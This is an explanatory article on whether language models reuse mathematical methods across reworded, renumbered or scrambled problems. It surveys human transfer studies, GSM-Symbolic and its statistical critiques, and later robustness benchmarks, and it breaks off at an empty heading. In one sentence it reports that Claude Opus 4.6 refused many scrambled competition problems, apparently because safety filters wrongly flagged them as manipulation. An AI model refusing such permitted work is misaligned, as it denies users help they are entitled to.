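# Do AI models reuse mathematical structure across problems that look different?

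## What does it mean to reuse mathematical structure, and how is it tested?

Two mathematical problems can need the same method even if they share no words, names or numbers. Someone who has learned to solve one may apply the method to the other, or may not see the connection. Applying a learned method to a different problem is called transfer, and psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. More recently, researchers have studied it in large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

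A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including many mathematical problems with their solutions. When it gets a new problem right, it may be applying a general method, or it may be relying on the problem's resemblance to text from its training. The difference matters to anyone who wants help with a problem that nobody has written up yet. This includes AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, whenever they hand part of their reasoning to a model.

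### One method in different stories

Suppose one pipe fills an empty tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6. How long do they take together? The faster pipe fills 1/3 of the tank per hour and the slower one 1/6. Together they fill half the tank per hour, so they take 2 hours.

Now suppose that two walkers set out at the same moment from opposite ends of a road. One needs 3 hours for the whole road and the other needs 6. In an hour they cover 1/3 and 1/6 of the road, the gap between them shrinks by half the road, and they meet after 2 hours. The calculation is the same line by line: turn each time into a rate, add the rates, and divide one whole job by the sum. For any two times a and b, the answer is

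t = 1 / (1/a + 1/b) = ab / (a + b).

A problem's surface form is its wording, names, numbers, notation and story. Its structure is the quantities in it, the relations between them and the steps that solve it. The tank and road problems have different surface forms but the same structure.

A very small change of wording can change the mathematical structure of a problem. If the 6-hour pipe empties the tank instead of filling it, the rates subtract, 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, and the tank takes 6 hours to fill. This is a near-miss, a problem that looks almost the same as another but needs a different method or has a different answer. A near-miss can also share its structure with a problem that looks different. If two runners start together round a circular track in the same direction, one taking 3 hours a lap and the other 6, the faster gains 1/6 of a lap each hour and draws level again after 6 hours.

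| Story | Rates add | Rates subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes and a tank | Both pipes fill: 2 hours | One fills, one empties: 6 hours |
| People on foot | They walk towards each other: 2 hours | One laps the other: 6 hours |

A solver who sorts these four problems by story will group them by row, while one who sorts them by mathematical structure will group them by column.

A correct answer to any one of them is weak evidence of how the solver reached it. Someone who doesn't understand rates can get the tank problem right by dividing 6 by 3, which also gives 2, or by remembering the answer from a textbook. Neither approach works if the times are changed to 10 and 15 hours, because the right answer is then 6, while the division gives 1.5 and the remembered answer is still 2. New numbers don't distinguish a solver who adds fractions from one who supposes that the tank holds 30 litres and adds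 3 + 2 = 5 litres an hour, because both methods are sound and give 6. Written working helps to tell these two apart, but the steps a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### Isomorphic problems and transfer

An early definition of shared structure comes from Herbert Simon and John Hayes, who called two problems isomorphic if their successive situations map onto each other one to one, according to *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (Wu and Ismaili, 2026). The definition suits puzzles with fixed legal moves, where every position and move in one version has a counterpart in the other. Wu and Ismaili, who teach physics, object that it fits their subject badly, because people solve the same physics problem by different routes and there is then no single sequence of situations to match. Many researchers require only that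 both problems need the same core principles, and no definition is generally accepted.

A workable middle definition counts problems as isomorphic if they have different surface forms but the same steps solve them, once the parts of one are matched to the parts of the other. *ISOSCI*, a collection of paired science problems (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), also requires that the two problems in a pair rely on no common domain knowledge. Matching the parts takes real work under any of these definitions. In the example, the tank's volume corresponds to the length of the road, inflow to walking speed, and the moment the tank is full to the moment the walkers meet.

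Near transfer is using a learned method in a setting close to the one where the solver learned it, and far transfer is using it in a remote one. Going from pipes that fill a tank in 3 and 6 hours to pipes that fill it in 10 and 15 hours is near transfer. An example of far transfer is going from pipes to electrical resistors. By the formula given above, a 3-ohm and a 6-ohm resistor wired in parallel act like a single 2-ohm resistor, but a solver can apply the tank method here only after seeing that conductance plays the role of a pipe's fill rate.

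Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of debate over far transfer had made little progress because it compared unlike cases. They described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Some concern what the learner carries over, such as how specific the skill is and how much the learner has to remember unprompted. Others concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether other people are involved, and the medium. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but the conditions that would settle many of the main questions had not been tested at all. They considered it a mistake to summarize far transfer with a single figure. The same point applies to language models, since changes to a problem's names, story and scientific field may well each have quite different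 effects.

People, the comparison for AI models, are worse at reusing structure than one might expect. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had 27 undergraduates memorise three stories for what looked like a recall test. In one story, a general must capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Mines on the roads will go off under a large force but not a small one, so the general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. After a short break, the students got a medical problem. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

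Of the 12 students who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 found this solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 did. Both groups had recalled the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint had failed to notice that it applied, not forgotten it. Two of the three who succeeded without a hint gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so counting solutions alone would have wrongly credited them with using the analogy.

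The samples were small, and how often students noticed the analogy depended on the conditions. When Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories in a later experiment, 43% of students found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end.

Reed, Ackinclose and Voss (1990), in *Selecting analogous problems*, found the same gap between noticing shared structure and using it in ordinary algebra. They asked 52 college students which of two worked solutions they would prefer as a guide. For a question about a nurse mixing two strengths of acid, 41 students preferred the solution to a simpler question about a chemist diluting alcohol. Only 11 chose the solution about a grocer mixing almonds with peanuts, although its equation has exactly the form needed for the nurse question. The researchers then handed out solutions regardless of preference. Across four types of problem,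 an isomorphic solution, like the grocer's, raised the share of correct equations from 6% to 51%, while the simpler solution raised it from 5% to 12%.

One of the four types had the same structure as the tank problem: two painters work on one room, and two friends ride towards each other's houses. Of the 52 students, 47 picked the riders as the better guide to the painters. So people sometimes recognise shared structure without help, even when the problems look different. In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists among the field's generalisations that people often fail to recall analogous cases and tend to retrieve cases by surface features. She adds that other researchers later disputed these claims.

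### Accuracy on pairs, and why a score can fall

The most common test of a language model compares its accuracy on a set of problems with its accuracy on variants of them. The test is inexpensive, works on any model that answers questions, and measures what users care about. If accuracy is much lower on the variants and nothing else explains the difference, the model's success depended on surface form. Equal accuracy on both sets does not establish that the model reuses structure. Tank problems and walker problems are both common in textbooks, so a model could have learned to solve each kind separately, with nothing shared between the two.

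At least six things other than a failure to reuse structure can produce a fall:

1. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It raises the score on the originals, and the score on the variants may then be the better measure of what the model can do.
2. A harder variant. Even exact isomorphs can differ in difficulty. Some disguises of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs, take people many times as long as others.
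3. Heavier arithmetic. Pipes of 3.7 and 6.1 hours need the same method as pipes of 3 and 6, but the last step is now 22.57 divided by 9.8.
4. Ambiguous wording. If the walkers' problem omits that they set out at the same moment, it has no definite answer.
5. A faulty answer key, or a marking rule that rejects a correct answer.
6. Chance, which can easily account for a gap of a few points on a short test.

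Bad variants are common enough to matter, particularly when a machine writes them. Wu and Ismaili ran 13 multiple-choice mechanics questions through a chain of language-model agents 20 times and graded the 247 resulting questions. They judged 89% fully specified and solvable as written. One rejected question depended on the phrase "first-pass calculation", which has no fixed meaning in physics. In another, the correct distance was √65, about 8.06, but the options included 8 and the answer was given as "None of the above". About 5% of the questions no longer tested the original physics. If a benchmark used such variants unfiltered, a solver that had fully mastered the method could lose up to 11 percentage points.

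Marking also introduces errors. Abdaljalil and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 2% of the correct answer. They checked 50 responses to chemistry problems by hand and found that this rule had marked 3 of them wrong only because of rounding conventions.

Even a real performance gap between two well-matched problems can have more than one explanation. A model that solves the tank problem and fails the resistor problem may not know how resistors combine, or it may know the rule and fail to apply it, as the students without a hint failed to apply a story they had just memorised. Abdaljalil and colleagues infer that such a model must lack some knowledge, because the reasoning is the same in both problems, but this seems hasty given the second possibility. Stating the rule in the question, without mentioning tanks, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

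A more direct test is to ask the model which problems share a method, much as Reed and colleagues asked their students. If surface similarity and structure suggest different groupings, as in the table of pipes and people, a model that groups the problems by column can recognise structure when asked. But it may not use that ability when solving problems. The students in the algebra experiment could use solutions that most of them would not have picked, and a model could likewise name the right method and then use a different one.

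### Looking inside the network

Researchers cannot tell from answers alone whether two problems pass through the same machinery in a model, so some examine the machinery. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token keeps a running vector through all the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back in, so later layers can use earlier results. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the final vector at the last token.

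Each layer contains two kinds of components, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. In the tank problem, a head might carry the "3" and the "6" to the position where the answer has to appear. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output pattern to the stream, scaled by the result. A circuit is a small set of these heads and neurons that together carry out a computation.

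Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular component, since a component can be active during a calculation without affecting the result. The researcher runs the model on the pipe problem with times of 3 and 6 hours, where the answer is 2, and records the internal values. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence with 10 and 15 hours, where the answer is 6, but overwrites the output of one attention head, at one position, with the value from the first run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If the probability of "2" rises and that of "6" falls, the answer depends on something that head passes on. Repeating this for every head and every group of neurons shows which ones affect the answer.

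A researcher can apply the same operation across stories by copying internal values from the model's run on the walkers problem into its run on the tank problem. If the model then answers the tank problem as though it had the walkers' numbers, it represents both problems in the same form at that point in the network, which a researcher could not learn from accuracy scores.

Patching has limits. A component that matters in both stories may only be reading digits, which any arithmetic problem requires. The near-miss helps check this, since a component that adds rates should behave differently when one pipe drains the tank. Networks also tend to contain backup components that take over when a researcher disturbs the main ones, so a patch that has no effect does not prove that a component is unused. A pasted value can also push the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. The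 method requires access to a model's internal values, which the public has for open models but generally not for the strongest commercial ones.

### Training experiments and open problems

Researchers can also control what a model learns. They train one copy on tank problems and another on unrelated problems of similar length, then test both on the walker problems. Because the researchers chose the training material, a higher score for the first copy is evidence that the tank problems caused the improvement. Testing a finished model can't provide this evidence. The improvement may still not come from a shared method, because tank problems also give practice with fractions and with the expected answer format, and either could raise the score on the walker problems. Results from a small model trained on a narrow set of problems also don't automatically apply to a model trained on much of the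 written record.

Open problems in mathematics are the test closest to the use people have in mind. Nobody had the solution when training ended, so the model cannot have memorised it, and a proof that applies a known method from a distant field is a case of far transfer. Such cases show that transfer can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because successes are much more likely to be published than failed attempts, and because a mathematician may have suggested the method or steered the search. An obscure earlier paper may also have already made the connection.

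## Do models still solve a problem when only its wording, names or numbers change?

The mildest test of whether a model reuses structure is to change only a problem's names, numbers or wording and keep the method the same. The best-known math tests for language models are fixed lists of questions, so they can't test this. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems from 2021, has 1,319 test questions that anyone can download with their answers, so there is always a risk that a model has trained on them.

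A functional benchmark replaces each question with a template or a short program that produces fresh versions of it. Srivastava and colleagues built one in 2024 from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and measured the fall in a model's score with what they called the reasoning gap:

gap = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on new versions) / accuracy on originals.

The gap is relative, so a model that falls from 50% to 40% has the same 20% gap as one that falls from 10% to 8%. The falls below are in percentage points unless labeled relative. Two later benchmarks, Putnam-AXIOM and PutnamGAP, vary problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. PutnamGAP includes surface renames, which change only the names of variables and parameters.

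### GSM-Symbolic

The functional benchmark that drew the most public attention was *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. One of the original questions describes a collection of 62 toys with 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Subtracting the other toys from 62 leaves 14 bouncy balls. The template varies the numbers but keeps the answer a whole number.

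The study covered 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model received eight worked examples and then wrote out its steps. Scores varied a good deal from one set of 100 questions to the next. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

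For most models, the average score over the 50 sets was lower than the score on the 100 originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Three of the 25 models scored slightly or much higher on the new versions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that all models dropped. Changing only the names left the average close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it further and made scores more variable. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops.

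They also made questions longer by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, making the total $24, and a still harder one adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, making it $18. With two added clauses, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B and from 94.9% to 88% for GPT-4o, while o1-preview stayed at about 94%. These drops are weak evidence about the effect of surface form, because the longer questions need more steps and so have a different structure.

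The most widely quoted result came from a test that added irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the test, Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points lower than on GSM8K. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the ordinary new versions to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not generally restore its accuracy.

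Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile and might be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic. They hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

### How large a drop can chance produce?

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then averages 77% on new versions. The standard error of the first score, which measures how much it would typically vary with another 100 questions of the same kind, is

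√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. A 95% interval around the first score therefore runs from about 72% to 88%, and a 3-point drop says very little.

Comparing each new version with its original helps, because a question that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the other. Only the questions whose outcome changed then provide evidence of a difference. If three out of 100 questions go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right, the score drops 3 points. But three changes would all go the same way one time in four by luck alone. With 100 pairs, the smallest drop that can pass the usual 5% threshold is 6 points, and then only if six questions go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right.

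Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this kind of objection to GSM-Symbolic in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an article for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They treated each answer as a weighted coin toss and computed a 95% interval for each model's score on the 100 original problems. For Llama3-8B-instruct and GPT-4o, the full range of scores on the 50 new sets fell within that interval. So the variation that had surprised the Apple researchers was no larger than one would expect from models that sometimes make mistakes.

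The two groups also disagreed about the average drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores, and they found a statistically significant difference for nearly every model. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is itself an estimate from 100 questions. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that the drops are not significant if the original score is treated as an estimate, but they rejected the coin-toss model. They argued that someone who has understood a question gets it right every time, so changing a name should never turn a right answer into a wrong one, as it sometimes did for Gemma2-9B.

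That reply supports the paper's claim that models are sensitive to surface form better than its claim that contamination inflated their scores. A model whose answer changes when Sophie becomes Emma is sensitive to surface form, even if its average score stays the same. But if as many of its answers become right as become wrong, its score on the original questions was not inflated, and there is no decline for contamination to explain.

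### Larger numbers and a second look at 20 models

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions could have larger numbers than the originals. In the toy problem, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it can't produce the original question. From tests on plain addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole reported drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the estimated difference was less than 1 point. This was one template out of 100, so it showed only that larger numbers could explain some of the drop.

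In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the original 25 models, all with openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Across the whole set, the numbers in the new versions were larger than those in the originals. The two distributions differ by up to 12 percentage points, far more than chance would produce.

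To test the drops, they fitted a mixed model for each language model separately:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and b measures how much harder the new versions are. The term u is a random effect, a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates that accounts for how hard that question is for the AI model. Without u, the analysis would treat the 50 versions of one question as independent evidence. The researchers refitted the statistical model 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates to see how stable b was.

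Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce an average of one significant result by chance, even if no model had really got worse. After correction for this, only the drop for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, remained significant. Its score fell from 60% to 39.7%.

The other drops were not necessarily zero. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average change over all 20 was a loss of 5.3 points. A test in which each model answers only 100 original questions, once each, can easily miss a real drop of that size. But all 20 models answered the same questions, so a single shared cause could have lowered all their scores.

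Larger numbers are one such cause. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by the size of its numbers (the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so a question containing 10 and 100 scores 3) and added the score to the mixed model. The drop was then no longer significant in four of the eight models that had a significant one. When they asked models to write a short Python program and ran it to get the answer, phi-2 no longer did consistently worse on the new versions. Its accuracy rose from 63% on the originals to 66.6% on the new versions with one program format, and fell from 66% to 63.8% with another. So phi-2 could set up the reworded problems about as well as the originals, but made more arithmetic mistakes on them when it did the calculations itself.

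Small arithmetic error rates add up over several steps, so they could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed this explanation because the models they checked made few errors with numbers of this size. Of the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If errors are independent, a solution with four calculations has no arithmetic mistake 95.7% of the time at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. The difference is 2.3 points, compared with the model's 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

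Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in Gemma-2-9b's and Mathstral-7B's scores except reliance on learned patterns. But the drop shrank to less than 1 point when the worked examples listed what was given and what was wanted before the solution. The models recovered so easily that they must have had the method available, though they did not always use it.

The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Gemma-7b's score had reportedly fallen by 24.4 points, from 50% to 25.6%, but in the rerun it fell by only 0.3 points. The original table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned counterpart the same score and standard deviation on the new versions of the problems, although their scores on the original problems are 17 points apart. Four other pairs of related models also share a score on the new versions. A copying error seems the most likely explanation,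 though software versions may have differed too. The same duplication probably explains the oddest result in the table, a 13.6-point improvement for Llama3-8B, which lost 7.6 points in the rerun.

### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

These statistical objections don't apply to the test with irrelevant clauses, where even GPT-4o lost more than 30 points, but it is unclear whether those clauses were as irrelevant as the researchers intended. Apple did not release the questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate them in March 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. When GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the 945 usable questions that resulted, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

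A second model, GPT-5.5, then judged which added clauses a reasonable reader could safely ignore, and passed only 117 of the 945. For example, it rejected a clause stating that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes the player's score, but passed one about a discount for purchases larger than the one in the question. On the 117 remaining questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

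This is good evidence that carelessly written clauses can greatly reduce accuracy in models that have no trouble with truly irrelevant ones. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 results. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test can't rule out a small loss. A language model also chose which questions to keep, and it may have favoured clauses that language models find easy to ignore. When a different model made the selection as a check, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the losses were still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

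Some of the errors in Apple's published examples are also hard to blame on ambiguous wording. In the kiwi problem, small kiwis still count toward the total. In another example, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year", and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, even though the question states that the lower prices were last year's.

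Changing the names and numbers in a problem lowers Haiku 4.5's accuracy only slightly. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, tested it on 1,000 pairs of original and new questions from GSM-Symbolic. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in 5. Letting the model write programs did not reduce the drop, which was 1.7 points when it wrote one program per question and 1.4 when it wrote and ran code in stages.

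Kutakh's p-value of 0.096 is for a comparison of the three ways of solving, not for the drop. An exact test on the 23 questions that changed gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the drop would be unlikely to be luck if the pairs were independent. But they aren't, because they come from only 100 templates, with about ten pairs each, and a few awkward templates could cause most of the breaks. In one of them, Allan has 40 cannoli, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That number could be the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has.

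### New stories around the same numbers

Changing a problem's numbers also changes the arithmetic, so some researchers keep the numbers fixed and rewrite the story. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) took 130 high-school competition problems and had language models write four new versions of each, with new settings and variable names but the same numbers and answers. They then corrected these versions by hand. Of the 34 models tested, 28 scored lower on the new versions. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 96.1% to 96.4%.

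The results have no error bars. GPT-5's loss of 0.77 points is equivalent to one question out of 130. The Nemotron model's loss of 11.5 points is about three standard errors of its original score, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

A fault in one of the published examples suggests that part of the loss comes from the questions. In the original, two dog walkers look after 16 and 12 dogs. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first took on 4x more dogs as if x of the second's dogs moved to the first. This gives

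(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x),

and so x = 5. The new version gives Alice 16 first editions and Bob 12 signed copies, with y in place of x, and compares the number of Alice's first editions to the number of Bob's signed copies. But if Bob gives Alice y signed copies, she still has only 16 first editions. The right-hand side becomes 16 / (12 − y), and the answer is 8. A model that read this question carefully would answer 8 and lose the mark, since the answer key still says 5. How many of the 520 new versions have such a fault is unclear, but a few would be enough to explain a loss of 1 or 2 points in a strong model.

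*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed grade-school questions more drastically. It used language models to write new stories for GSM8K questions while keeping the numbers and answer the same, so a plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. Two people then checked every question. The researchers tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 14 settings in total.

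All 14 models did worse on the new stories, losing between 2.6 points (GPT-5 at medium effort) and 6.8 points (Llama 3.1 405B). Plain paraphrases of GSM8K had much less effect, ranging from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2.5. The losses were larger when the researchers invented new stories for questions that GSM-Symbolic had already altered. GPT-5 at medium effort lost 7.6 points on these, compared with 1.3 on the GSM-Symbolic questions without new stories.

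These losses probably overstate how much a new story lowers a model's score, because Singh and colleagues filtered out mainly easy questions. Before the main test, three other models answered every new question. If all three were right, they kept the question only if its wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. Suppose a model can solve 950 of 1,000 new questions, and a filter discards half of those 950 and none of the 50 it fails. The model's score drops from 95% to about 90%, though it is no worse at handling new stories. The real filter used other models' answers, which weakens the effect, but questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. When the filter was at its strictest and removed every question that all three models got right, the average relative drop reached about 28%.

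*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) presents algebra problems from an older study of human problem solving in three forms, two of which drop the story. In the story form of one problem, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and is away for six hours, and the solver has to find how far out of town he went. The symbolic form asks for x in x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, and the third form describes that equation in words. The structure resembles that of the two pipes filling a tank, with time per mile in place of tank per hour.

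Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often got a problem right in one form and wrong in another, though overall accuracy differed only modestly between forms. Changing the numbers in the story also lowered accuracy. However, Nath and colleagues allowed the models to give only a final answer in this part of the study, so the results don't show what the same models can do when they write out their steps. The forms also ask for slightly different things. The solver has to turn the story into an equation first, and "how far did he go" could mean the whole round trip, which is twice x.

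### Scrambled text and scrambled names

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes the surface of problems more drastically, by making them hard to read. It applies 13 mechanical transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. Some replace words or symbols and supply a key. Others reverse the words, interleave the text with a second problem, or write it into a grid along a winding path. The mathematics stays the same, and the prompt explains how to undo every transformation except the simplest, which adds double negatives.

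Averaged over all 13 transformations, accuracy fell by only 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time. It fell by up to 54% for open models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The refusals make the model less useful for such prompts, but they don't show how well it can do the mathematics.

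The open models' failures depended heavily on the kind of change. All the models handled substituted words relatively well. Transformations that split words into single characters caused most of the drop in scores, because language models read text in chunks of several characters. When the text wound back and forth in rows, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model, solved 16%. When it wound up and down in columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing it. On one transformation, an open model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem, against a limit of about 32,000, and solved none. A model has to unscramble a problem before it can apply a method to it, so a low score could reflect a failure at either step. High scores are easier to interpret, because solving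 a scrambled problem requires both steps.

Formal proofs allow a cleaner test of name changes because a computer checks every step, so lucky guesses and faulty answer keys can't distort the score. The Natural Number Game is a set of exercises in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. The player proves basic facts of arithmetic, such as a + b = b + a, from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, replaced the names of all definitions, operations and theorems in 68 of these problems with increasingly random strings. The prompt contained everything needed for a proof, but it no longer had words like "add" to hint at what the symbols meant.

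Five models tried each problem five times at each of six levels of scrambling. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell significantly. For GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, all trained to reason at length before answering, the differences between levels were not significant. Li concludes that these three kept their accuracy without familiar names, which slightly overstates the result. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is compatible with a modest loss, which is hard to detect with 68 problems.

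All five models took longer when the names were scrambled. Li takes this as a sign that the models had to reconstruct the meaning of the symbols. Part of the delay may be due to random strings usually taking more tokens to read and write than ordinary words.

One limitation Li lists is that a model might recognise ordinary arithmetic behind the scrambled names and use what it already knows. No model's output mentioned doing this. But doing so would count as reusing structure, because the model would have recognised a familiar system of axioms under meaningless names.

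### Which models still lose accuracy?

The results so far differ more between models than between kinds of change, as a selection of scores shows.

| Model | What changed | Originals (%) | New versions (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Names and numbers | 60.0 | 39.7 | Długosz and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | Names and numbers | 90.0 | 87.6 | Długosz and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Names and numbers | 95.0 | 94.9 | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
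| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Names and numbers | 97.9 | 96.6 | Kutakh |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | Story and variable names | 75.4 | 63.8 | Kirtane and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Story and variable names | 97.7 | 96.9 | Kirtane and colleagues |

A weaker version of the 2024 finding still holds for small open models. They probably lose a few points when names and numbers change, and some lose more when the story changes. But part of the loss is due to larger numbers in the changed problems, and models vary too much to support a single conclusion about how they all reason.

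Changing the names, numbers or wording of school-level problems typically lowers the scores of the strongest models of 2025 and early 2026 by only 0 to 3 points, and much of that drop could be due to faulty questions or chance. Scores fall further on GSM-SEM, but that test filtered out easy questions. At this level of difficulty, then, these models can solve problems that differ from the versions they saw in training. AI companies have since released stronger models, and there is no obvious reason they would do worse.

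We can learn little more about such models from school-level problems. A model that already solves 97% of the original problems makes few errors to compare, and it has been trained on thousands of word problems that use the same methods.

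## Do models carry a method into a new setting?

Researchers have used harder problems to test what happens when more than the wording changes. One approach keeps the plan of a solution but changes the setting and the answer, so a model can't succeed by remembering the old answer or copying the old algebra.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote every Putnam problem from 1938 to 2024. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, has 1,051 original problems and five variants of each. Four are surface renames, which replace a letter such as r with a helpful description ("radius"), an unrelated word ("monument"), a misleading mathematical term ("perimeterlength") or a random string ("qzxwvtnp"). The fifth is a kernel rewrite, which changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the solution.

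### From an old proof to a new problem

To make a kernel rewrite, OpenAI's o3 model breaks the official solution into a graph of intermediate claims, with arrows showing which claims follow from which. It then replaces each claim with a short label for the method used, such as "move terms". Next it changes something at the start of the graph, reworks each later claim by the same method, and turns the final result into a new question. Five separate runs of o3 check the new problem and its solution, and the variant enters the benchmark only after all five approve it twice in a row.

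A problem from 1938 asks for the best shape for a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. The surface area S is fixed and the volume V should be as large as possible. If r is the radius and h is the height of each piece, then

S = 2πrh + 2πr√(h² + r²) and V = (5/3)πr²h.

The official solution has five steps: write S and V in terms of r and h, use the fixed area to eliminate h, set the derivative of V to zero, check the ends of the range, and use the best r to find the ratio h/r. The answer is h/r = 2/√5, or about 0.89.

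The kernel rewrite has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and counts the cylinder's flat bottom as part of the surface. Now

S = 2πrh + πr√(r² + h²/4) + πr² and V = (7/6)πr²h.

The same five steps still work, but the ratio x = h/r is now about 1.55, the solution of 15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0.

The rewritten problem needs the same plan as the original, but the algebra is harder. In the original, isolating the square root and squaring both sides makes the h² terms cancel, so the solver only needs a linear equation to eliminate h. In the rewrite, those terms don't cancel, and the solver faces a quadratic and then a cubic with no simple root. Even someone who knew the plan perfectly would have more chances to make a mistake.

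### Accuracy on the rewrites

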